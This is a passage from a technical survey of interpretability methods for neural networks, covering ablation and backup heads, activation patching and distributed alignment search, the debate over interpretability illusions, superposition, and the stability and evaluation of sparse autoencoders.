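| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Effect of deleting the head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of deleting the head after the name movers | 0.758 |
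| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

The eight top-ranked heads included four of the known backups. When Gong and colleagues deleted other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at similar depth, AUROC fell to 0.40, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing. Holding LayerNorm's scaling fixed raised AUROC to 0.983. The backups still kept about 80% of their growth in importance, so rescaling accounts for only part of that growth.

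This benchmark favours the method, because Wang and colleagues found the backups in much the same way. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set from attention patterns, weights and direct effects in the intact model. This set contained five heads, three of them known backups, and the method scored 0.983 on it.

They also tested whether the selected heads produce the compensation. They deleted the name movers and held the top eight heads at their original outputs so that these heads could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the known backups and 0.27 for random heads, though the random result varied widely. In a second test, a circuit without backups differed from the full model by 0.47 in its response to losing the name movers, and adding the top eight heads reduced this gap to 0.24. Heads chosen by the cruder score in the third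 row of the table reduced it further, to 0.18, although that score was much worse at identifying the backups.

Results were weaker for heads other than the known backups. In twelve tests covering four kinds of attention head, the score's rank correlation with measured repair averaged only 0.12, though it was positive in eleven. Gong and colleagues also used the method on eight other models to complete circuits for repeating earlier text. The heads it selected always outperformed random heads, but they outperformed the next most obvious candidates on only five models.

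Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component if we examine each component separately in the intact model. Deleting head C while A is working, for example, changes nothing. The real backups are easier to find. Ranking heads by how closely their activity follows the name movers' activity gave an AUROC of 0.93 without deleting anything, and ranking them by attention to the right name gave 0.96.

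### Standing counterweights or dormant backups

If backups are dormant, their contribution should stay flat as the main heads weaken, then rise at some threshold. If they are always active and offsetting the main heads, their contribution should change with the first small reduction. Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant, but they also scaled down the name movers in steps and measured how much further damage deleting a backup caused on average.

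| Share of the name movers' output removed | Further damage from deleting a backup |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

The increase is almost steady, and the backups already have a small effect at 0%. This fits standing counterweights better than a shared threshold. But both studies average over many prompts, which can hide switches. If a head switches on at a different dose for each prompt, and those doses are evenly spread, its average response is a straight line. Measuring each prompt separately at many doses would distinguish the two explanations.

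Strengthening the main heads would be another way to tell a counterweight from a dormant backup. A counterweight should then contribute even less than in the intact model, while a dormant backup should stay at zero. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* doesn't test this case because its doses stop at 1, the intact value.

Rushing and Nanda describe an experiment that fits either account. When researchers gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began copying names. Something between the two groups of heads normally suppresses this copying, but the experiment doesn't show whether the suppression fades gradually or stops at a threshold. Rushing and Nanda suggest that an early head may perform a task and signal that it is done, so that later heads perform the task only if the signal is missing.

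Each account may be right for some components. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* does not rule out a component that barely responds at ordinary doses and activates only after a deletion. Head 10.6 may be one. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup because its direct effect rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they deleted all three name movers. The dose experiment varied only two of the name movers, stayed within natural activations, and found a slope of −0.012 with a standard error of 0.007, too small to distinguish from zero.

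## Swapping activations between inputs

Unlike deletion, activation patching can test what information a component carries. Researchers choose two prompts that differ in one property, replace the component's activation on one prompt with its activation on the other, and check whether the model answers as if that property had changed. A property usually takes up only part of a component's activation, so researchers often swap only that part. The resulting mixture may be an activation that no input produces.

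### Patching along a direction

Suppose a property lies along one direction in activation space, given by a vector $v$ of length 1. Let $h$ be the activation on the prompt we want to change (the target) and $h'$ the activation on the other prompt (the source). Patching along $v$ gives the target the source's value in that direction and leaves the rest of the activation alone:

$$\hat{h} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v.$$

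In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the target might be "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", and the source might be the same text with "John and Mary" instead. The right answer is "Mary" for both, but the S-inhibition heads signal a different position for the repeated name. If $v$ carries that signal, patching along it should make the name mover heads attend to the wrong position, and the model should answer "John".

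An interchange intervention makes this kind of swap in both a network and a proposed algorithm. The researcher writes an algorithm with a named variable, such as "does the repeated name come first?", sets that variable to its value on the source prompt, and records the algorithm's new answer. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) states that a perfect score for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and the algorithm.

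Researchers seldom know $v$ in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, finds it by gradient descent. DAS learns a matrix $R$ that rotates the activation into new coordinates, swaps some of them, and rotates back:

$$\hat{h} = R^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,R\,h + D\,R\,h'\big].$$

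$D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate to swap and a 0 for each one to keep. The network's weights stay fixed while training adjusts $R$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log p\big(c_k \mid x_k, \hat{h}_k\big),$$

where $c_k$ is the algorithm's answer after the swap on prompt $x_k$. With a single coordinate, this is patching along one direction. The user has to choose how many coordinates to swap, but a variant called Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the number too. The restriction to linear maps matters, because a flexible enough non-linear map can match any network to any algorithm.

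In the original DAS experiments, the alignments were perfect for two relations, equality and lexical entailment (whether one word implies another). On closer inspection, the entailment variable broke down into parts that encoded which words were present, so the perfect alignment did not show that the network stored the relation as a unit.

### An effect from two idle directions

DAS training favours any direction that produces the desired answer, whether or not the network normally uses it. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) use a network with three hidden units to show how this can mislead. For an input $x$, the units take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is their sum with weights $(0, 2, 1)$, which is $0 \cdot x + 2 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot x = x$.

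The first unit varies with the input but has a weight of 0, so it is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is 0 on every input, so it is dormant. Only the third carries the signal.

Now patch from another input $x'$ along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the two idle units. The target's value along $v$ is $x/\sqrt{2}$ and the source's is $x'/\sqrt{2}$. The formula adds the difference, $(x' - x)/\sqrt{2}$, times $v$:

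$$\hat{h} = (x, 0, x) + \left(\frac{x'-x}{2},\, \frac{x'-x}{2},\, 0\right) = \left(\frac{x+x'}{2},\, \frac{x'-x}{2},\, x\right).$$

The new output is $2 \cdot \frac{x'-x}{2} + x = x'$, exactly as if we had replaced the third unit. The disconnected unit supplies the difference between the inputs, and the patch transfers half of it to the dormant unit. With $x = 1$ and $x' = 5$, the possible swaps give:

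| What we swap | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, in the MLP block of layer 8. This block sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to IOI. Its 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations cannot affect anything outside the block. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for name position and patched along it, then patched again without the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions. For comparison, they also patched along a DAS direction in the residual stream after layer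 8. Every part of the stream can affect some later component, so they removed the part of this direction that the name movers' queries cannot read.

| What they swapped | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP block, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP block, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
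| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A 100% reduction in the model's preference means it no longer prefers either name, and a larger reduction means it prefers the wrong one on average. The MLP direction removed nearly half the preference, although swapping the whole block slightly strengthened it. Overfitting is unlikely to explain this result, since the test prompts used new names, objects, places and templates. Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction eliminated most of its effect. The residual stream direction's effect survived the same test. The researchers had separately used gradients to compute the direction that most shifts the name movers' attention, and its cosine similarity with the residual stream direction was 0.78.

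Makelov and colleagues also used DAS to change GPT-2 XL's answers to factual prompts, for example to make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Patching along the learned directions worked, but the effect disappeared without the directions' disconnected part, and swapping the whole MLP activation barely moved the logits. They link this result to model editing, where changing a layer's weights can change the model's answer about a fact that the layer may not store.

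They expect such directions in almost any MLP block that lies between two communicating components. Each one combines two other directions. The first can push the output the right way, and it exists because the block can write to every dimension of the residual stream. The second tracks the property without affecting the output. It exists because the block reads a stream that contains the property, so its neurons vary with the property even if the block plays no part in the task.

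### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who created DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think a direction that controls the output reveals how the network represents something, even if no one expected to find it there. They first argue that removing the disconnected part can make a good direction fail too. In the toy network, the third unit's direction $(0, 0, 1)$ is the sum of $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, which cannot affect the output, and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. When they patch along the second part with $x = 1$ and $x' = 5$, the output rises from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the full change to 5.

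The vector in this calculation is shorter than the patching formula requires. If we rescale $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ to length 1, the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would widen the gap, but here rescaling closes it. The idle direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ also gives 5 when treated the same way, because only one direction in this network reaches the output. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works in an MLP block, where 768 dimensions reach the output.

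A deeper objection is that what counts as "idle" depends on the coordinates. If we describe the first two units by their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$, the hidden values become $(x/\sqrt{2},\, x/\sqrt{2},\, x)$ and the weights become $(\sqrt{2}, -\sqrt{2}, 1)$. The network then computes $x - x + x$. In this description, the patched direction carries a real copy of the input, which another copy normally cancels. Wu and colleagues see no reason to prefer either description.

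They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. An IIA of 4.2%, for a model that gets 91.6% of the prompts right, looks to them like a failure to find anything. The logit difference can fall by half without any change in behaviour, for example when the probability of the right name goes from 0.505 to 0.5025. In the factual recall experiment, each direction came from a single pair of facts, so DAS may have learned only to return the second fact's answer.

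IIA is a poor guide to what one component contributes, although the objection about single pairs is strong. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, their learned direction reached 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block. They then tried attention heads 6 and 10 in layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had identified as S-inhibition heads. Head 6 alone scored 0%, and the two together scored below 20%. A component can matter without flipping the answer by itself. Makelov and colleagues therefore preferred the logit difference, since three components that each remove half of it would together change the answer.

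They had already conceded in their original paper that they could not rule out cancelling copies in any particular block. They find this implausible as a general account because it would imply that nearly every MLP block between two communicating components contains strong signals that cancel almost exactly. They also found a direction with an even larger effect after replacing the block's weights with random matrices, so the effect doesn't require anything the block learned. Describing the model in coordinates that mix heads with MLP blocks would also ignore evidence that the two perform different functions.

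The two sides moved closer in the conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). Atticus Geiger, who had helped create DAS and write the reply, joined as an author. The paper still describes an illusion but attributes it to "naïve approaches" and adds that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. It recommends patching the residual stream, where a signal cannot bypass the patch, and using other checks on a direction besides its effect on the answer.

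Both sides agree on what happens to the output, but they disagree about whether a swap that puts the network in an unusual state can reveal how it normally works. Even the uncontroversial swap in the toy network, replacing the third unit, produces $(1, 0, 5)$, which no input produces either. This is harmless there because nothing later in the network uses the first unit.

### States that no input produces

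Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call such states divergent and prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that swapping individual coordinates almost always produces some. Suppose a network's natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ lie on its edge. Replacing the second coordinate of the first point with that of the second gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because its distance from the centre is $r\sqrt{2}$.

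The general theorem is that every swap stays inside a region only if the region contains all combinations of its coordinates' values. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. Tilted boxes fail it, as does any region in which two coordinates are correlated. When a region fails, swaps between some pairs of activations land outside it, but the theorem doesn't establish how many pairs do this or how far outside the results land.

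Grant and colleagues therefore measured the divergence in language models for three methods:

- adding the average difference between two conditions to an activation in Llama-3-8B-Instruct
- replacing an activation in the same model with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it
- swapping activations with Boundless DAS, using the model and layer from *Interpretability at Scale*

The paper compares the altered activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. The paper stresses that such divergence does not make a method's conclusions wrong.

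By their definition, divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. It is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway (a unit or circuit that natural inputs leave inactive) and the researcher then takes the result as evidence about the normal mechanism. In one of their examples, a network outputs class A when any of three units is active. Natural inputs of class A activate the first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class B input activates only the third unit, so the answer changes to A as predicted, but through a pathway that the network doesn't use on natural inputs.

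Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. A researcher who only wants to control the output may not mind using a hidden pathway. A swap can also look harmless in one context and change the answer in another, so testing a few prompts may not reveal the problem.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS that pulls each altered activation towards the average of the natural activations with the same variable values. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on this penalty alone lowered the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed just above 99%. The learned directions also transferred better to new classes. However, the penalty reduces all divergence, and Grant and colleagues could not offer a general way to tell which divergence is harmful.

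### Planted pathways

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which successful swaps used a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by adding such pathways themselves. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two tasks, both with paired prompts, were choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a noun and choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that".

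Each planted unit measures the input to a later MLP block along some direction and activates only above a threshold. Liu and Chen set the threshold higher than any value on the benchmark prompts, so the pathways stay inactive on those prompts and don't change the models' answers. After each swap, they switched the pathways off. If a swap that had worked now failed, it had relied on the planted pathways, which are the wrong mechanism. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations.

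There were four kinds of pathway, three of which are visible in individual units. The first uses new units that are normally silent, the second pushes one existing neuron, and the third spreads a push over 64 neurons. The fourth, called in-range, spreads the push over 128 neurons and keeps each within its natural range, so only the combination is unusual.

On the gender task, measuring how far the altered activation lay from natural ones was worse than guessing at detecting swaps that worked by the wrong mechanism. These swaps were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were, perhaps because a planted pathway lets a small alteration change the decision, while the model's own mechanism needs a larger one.

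Liu and Chen's own detector looks at later layers instead. It runs the model again after the swap and forces each later MLP neuron to stay within the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer. If the logit difference between the two answers is $\text{LD}$ before this clamping and $\text{LD}_\Pi$ after it, the score is

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \text{sign}(\text{LD})\,(\text{LD} - \text{LD}_\Pi)\big)}{\text{median of } |\text{LD}| \text{ on natural prompts}}.$$

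A score of 1 means that clamping reduced the margin by as much as a typical prompt's entire margin. In a second version, the detector first moves each layer's activations to the nearest natural combination, estimated from 30 similar examples. The table shows each measure's AUROC for separating successes produced by the wrong mechanism from genuine ones on the gender task.

| Model | Distance, visible pathways | Clamping, visible pathways | Distance, in-range | Clamping, in-range | Second version, in-range |
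|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

On the agreement task, clamping scored 0.88 to 1.00 for visible pathways. These scores are high partly because forcing a silent unit to stay silent is almost the same operation as switching off the planted pathway. Liu and Chen treat the visible pathways as a sanity check and the in-range pathways as the real test, which no version of the detector passes reliably.

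When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the gender task with visible planted shortcuts present, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on those shortcuts. On the agreement task in GPT-2, where the model's own signal is strong, the share was at most 7%, but it was higher in the larger models. Penalising unusual activity in later layers cut the share on GPT-2's gender task from at least 98.5% to under 5%, but also lowered the success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%. The planted shortcuts are strong by design, so these results show how an optimiser behaves when a shortcut is present but don't measure how often real models contain one.

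To look for natural hidden pathways, Liu and Chen ran the detector on unmodified models and measured the share of successful swaps that scored above 1. For whole-activation swaps, average differences and ordinary DAS, this share was at most 0.8% in every model and task. They also tried a restricted DAS that could not use the main natural directions. In Pythia-6.9B, it still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples when only the largest direction of variation and the original DAS direction were excluded, and none of its 2,232 successes scored above 1. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that the real signal extends over many directions.

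Restricted DAS in Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With the same exclusions, 49 of its 154 successes on the agreement task and 10 of 71 on the gender task scored above 1, all at the last token. These swaps pushed normally active neurons outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call them candidates because clamping can trigger compensation in later layers and so exaggerate how much a decision depended on the unusual activity.

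The low counts elsewhere are reassuring only about pathways the detector can detect. In the models with planted pathways, a score above 1 identified 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes for visible pathways, but at most 2.6% for in-range ones. The detector also does not check attention heads or earlier tokens. All these swaps were in the residual stream, the site Makelov and colleagues recommend, so they do not show how often the problem arises inside MLP blocks.

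## Choosing the units of description

Wu and colleagues pointed out that whether a direction looks idle depends on the units researchers use to describe the network. Probes, ablations and patches all depend on this choice. It can affect whether a linear probe can recover the board state from a network trained on Othello moves, or how large a circuit appears.

### Rotating the residual stream

Each component of a transformer reads the residual stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. Let $x$ be the stream, $W_{\text{in}}$ a reading matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$ a writing matrix and $R$ a rotation, so that $RR^\top = I$. Suppose we replace $x$ with $xR$, every $W_{\text{in}}$ with $R^\top W_{\text{in}}$, and every $W_{\text{out}}$ with $W_{\text{out}}R$. Each component then receives

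$$(xR)(R^\top W_{\text{in}}) = xW_{\text{in}},$$

which is what it received before. It adds a rotated copy of its old output to the rotated stream, so the network computes the same function (if we set aside details of normalisation).

For example, suppose the stream is $(5, 0)$ and a neuron reads it with weights $(1, 0)$, so the neuron's input is 5. Applying the same rotation to both can turn the stream into $(3, 4)$ and the weights into $(0.6, 0.8)$. The neuron's input is still $0.6 \cdot 3 + 0.8 \cdot 4 = 5$, but the information that was in one coordinate is now in two.

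Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested random rotations on a model with 200 million parameters, after simplifying its normalisation so that no coordinate was special. The rotations changed the loss by much less than a different random seed does. However, some coordinates in trained models still behave differently from the rest. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values, which random axes would not produce.

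The three researchers provisionally blame Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales the update to each weight separately. A LessWrong post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains why Adam could have this effect. If we rotate a network's parameters, train it and rotate them back, plain gradient descent gives the same model as training without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one. The extreme values seem to be a side effect, because when the researchers trained models whose stream used different axes from their layers, the extremes disappeared from the stream and performance stayed the same.

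*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports that separately trained transformers differ by a nearly random rotation. A coordinate in one model therefore has little to do with the coordinate of the same number in another. The paper also reports that a single matrix, fitted to one batch of activations, is enough to transfer learned features between models.

The nonlinear function in an MLP block acts on each neuron separately. ReLU, for instance, replaces negative values with zero, so it turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate $(1, -1)$ by 45 degrees to $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. Because rotation changes the result, researchers say the neurons form a privileged basis. This makes training more likely to align meaningful properties with single neurons, but does not guarantee it.

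### Three features in two dimensions

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

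The network stores the sum of the active features' directions. To read a feature, it takes the dot product of this sum with the feature's direction and applies ReLU.

| Active features | Stored vector | Dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(1, 0)$ | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | $(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | $(0, 0)$ | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

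A single active feature is recovered exactly, two are each recovered at half strength, and three cancel out. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only about 3 inputs in 10,000, so the arrangement rarely causes errors. But neither coordinate corresponds to a single feature. The first responds to all three, and the second is positive for feature 2 and negative for feature 3.

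In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. They trained networks to compress five synthetic features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were always active, the network stored only the two most important ones. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in opposing pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as a pentagon. Networks without a ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions. The researchers caution that it is very unclear how far these results apply to real networks.

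### Interpreting single neurons

To find out what a neuron represents, researchers often look at the inputs that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) did this with sentences from four collections. Among Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about what a song meant. Among Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described an event. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have seen a clear pattern and been misled about what the neuron represents.

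Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets whose sentences most activated a neuron, 82% of the sets whose sentences lay furthest along a random direction, and 14% of the randomly drawn sets. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main reasons: each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to lie close together and resemble one another, whether or not the network uses that direction. The "neurons" in the study were coordinates of BERT's running vector after its last layer, and the architecture gives little reason to expect these coordinates to be more meaningful than random directions.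 The paper recommends testing every interpretation on several datasets.

Even a neuron that responds consistently to one thing may matter little. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selectively units in image classifiers responded to one class:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

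where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation on the class it responds to most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its mean activation on all other classes. They then set each unit to zero and measured the damage. In a network for handwritten digits, selectivity and damage had a rank correlation of only 0.095. In networks for small photographs it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less.

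Deleting one unit at a time can mislead because another unit may carry the same information, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out. A stronger test is to penalise selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes such an experiment, in which networks didn't need selective units and sometimes did better without them.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

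If superposition is common, researchers need a way to find the overlapping directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, which rewrites an activation $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction, scaled to length 1. Training adjusts the weights on millions of activations to minimise

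$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second keeps most strengths at zero. A variant called TopK drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest strengths. Neither version measures whether the network itself uses these directions.

The sparsity penalty can make an SAE learn features other than the ones the network uses. Suppose a network represents "animal" along a direction $a$ and "dog" along a perpendicular direction $d$. Every dog is an animal, so a dog produces the activation $a + d$. An SAE with the features $a$ and $d$ represents a dog by activating both at strength 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. An SAE that replaces $d$ with the combined direction $(a + d)/\sqrt2$ needs only that feature, at strength $\sqrt2$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Both SAEs reconstruct dogs and other animals perfectly, but the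 second has a lower loss.

In the second SAE, the "animal" feature is active for every animal except dogs. Researchers call this feature absorption, because the dog feature has absorbed the information that a dog is an animal. Every example that activates the "animal" feature shows an animal, so a researcher would probably give it that label and might then conclude that the network doesn't treat dogs as animals.

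The training loss can also make features split as the dictionary grows, because with enough room the loss is lower with separate features for dogs, cats and horses than with a general one for animals. Leask and colleagues found that features vary with dictionary size and can be merged across dictionaries (summarised in Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*). Nobody knows the right dictionary size for a real layer. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that a dictionary with too few features must omit or combine concepts, while one with too many will contain unused or duplicate features.

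### Different seeds, different features

Even dictionaries of the same size can contain different features. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and varying only the starting weights. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 45 degrees). By this fairly loose standard, 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Even with training on up to 10 billion tokens, about 8% of features reappeared this rarely.

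When sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained with different random seeds, the fraction of features they share depends on the model, the SAE and the rule used to match features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites an earlier study by Paulo and Belrose that found only about 30% of features shared between seeds.

The unstable features in GPT-2 were also less important. Deleting them harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction less than deleting a quarter as many stable features. The comparison used fewer stable features because those activate more often. The unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

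Two features with similar directions may still activate on different inputs. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) therefore compared the effect of deleting a feature from an image model with that of deleting its closest match from an SAE trained with a different seed. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects was at most half the size of the first effect. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model and layer, while none did when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random directions. The matches are therefore far from arbitrary, but researchers cannot assume that matched features are interchangeable.

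*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains one of the known mathematical conditions under which a sparse description is unique. It uses the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than $2m$, no activation has two different descriptions with at most $m$ features each. In the three-feature example, any two directions are independent but all three add up to zero, so the spark is 3. One-feature descriptions are therefore unique, but two-feature descriptions may not be, since $w_1 + w_2 = -w_3$. Here, requiring strengths to be nonnegative would rule out $-w_3$.

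The same paper cites a proof that a TopK SAE with exact sparsity and no reconstruction error has unique features. Real SAEs don't meet this condition. For example, the ones Gerasimov and colleagues trained left about 11% of the variance unexplained. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether SAEs learn dictionaries with unique descriptions, and the standard encoder may be too simple to find them. Some recent proofs show that SAEs recover the true features, but *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes that these proofs make specific assumptions about the data, such as extreme sparsity.

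### Comparisons with random networks and random features

Researchers often justify using an SAE by showing that people or language models can describe its features. In the automated version, a language model writes a description of a feature from examples, and a test then measures how well the description predicts where the feature activates. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to copies with random weights. In many settings, SAEs trained on the two kinds of model scored about the same, though the gap was larger for the smallest models.

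A random network has learned nothing, but it still receives text and gives each word a consistent activation. An SAE can therefore find features such as "the word 'river'" that are real and easy to describe. As a control, Heap and colleagues removed this consistency from the trained model by giving each word a new random embedding every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. Features of the trained models activated on a wider range of words in later layers, while those of the random models still activated on only one or a few. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the network has computed anything, but a comparison with a random copy can show which features need explaining. Gerasimov and colleagues found stability across seeds more informative, because few features were stable when they trained SAEs on a random GPT-2.

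In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find the right features when the true features are known. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and TopK recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another type, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200. So the task was solvable at least when features were equally common, and explained variance did not show which SAEs had solved it.

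They then trained SAEs on real language models while restricting some parts to random values. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on the 12th layer of Gemma-2-2B. Concept detection is the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the most relevant feature, where guessing would score 0.5. Editing measures whether swapping features can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.

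| SAE | Explained variance | Concept detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Random baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, and fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure, and the closest results came mostly from baselines whose directions could still change during training, provided they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random start. That limit allows a learned component of length 0.6, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, so a direction described as "near random" can still learn a considerable amount. But when Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, concept detection fell only to 0.637 and editing to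 0.681.

Trained SAEs still did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for concept detection and 20 of 30 for editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

### Testing the benchmarks

Chanin examined SAEBench, a standard collection of benchmarks. He trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations with known features, then added an oracle built from those features and three degraded SAEs, two with random weights and one with shuffled directions. A sound test should rank the oracle first and the degraded SAEs last.

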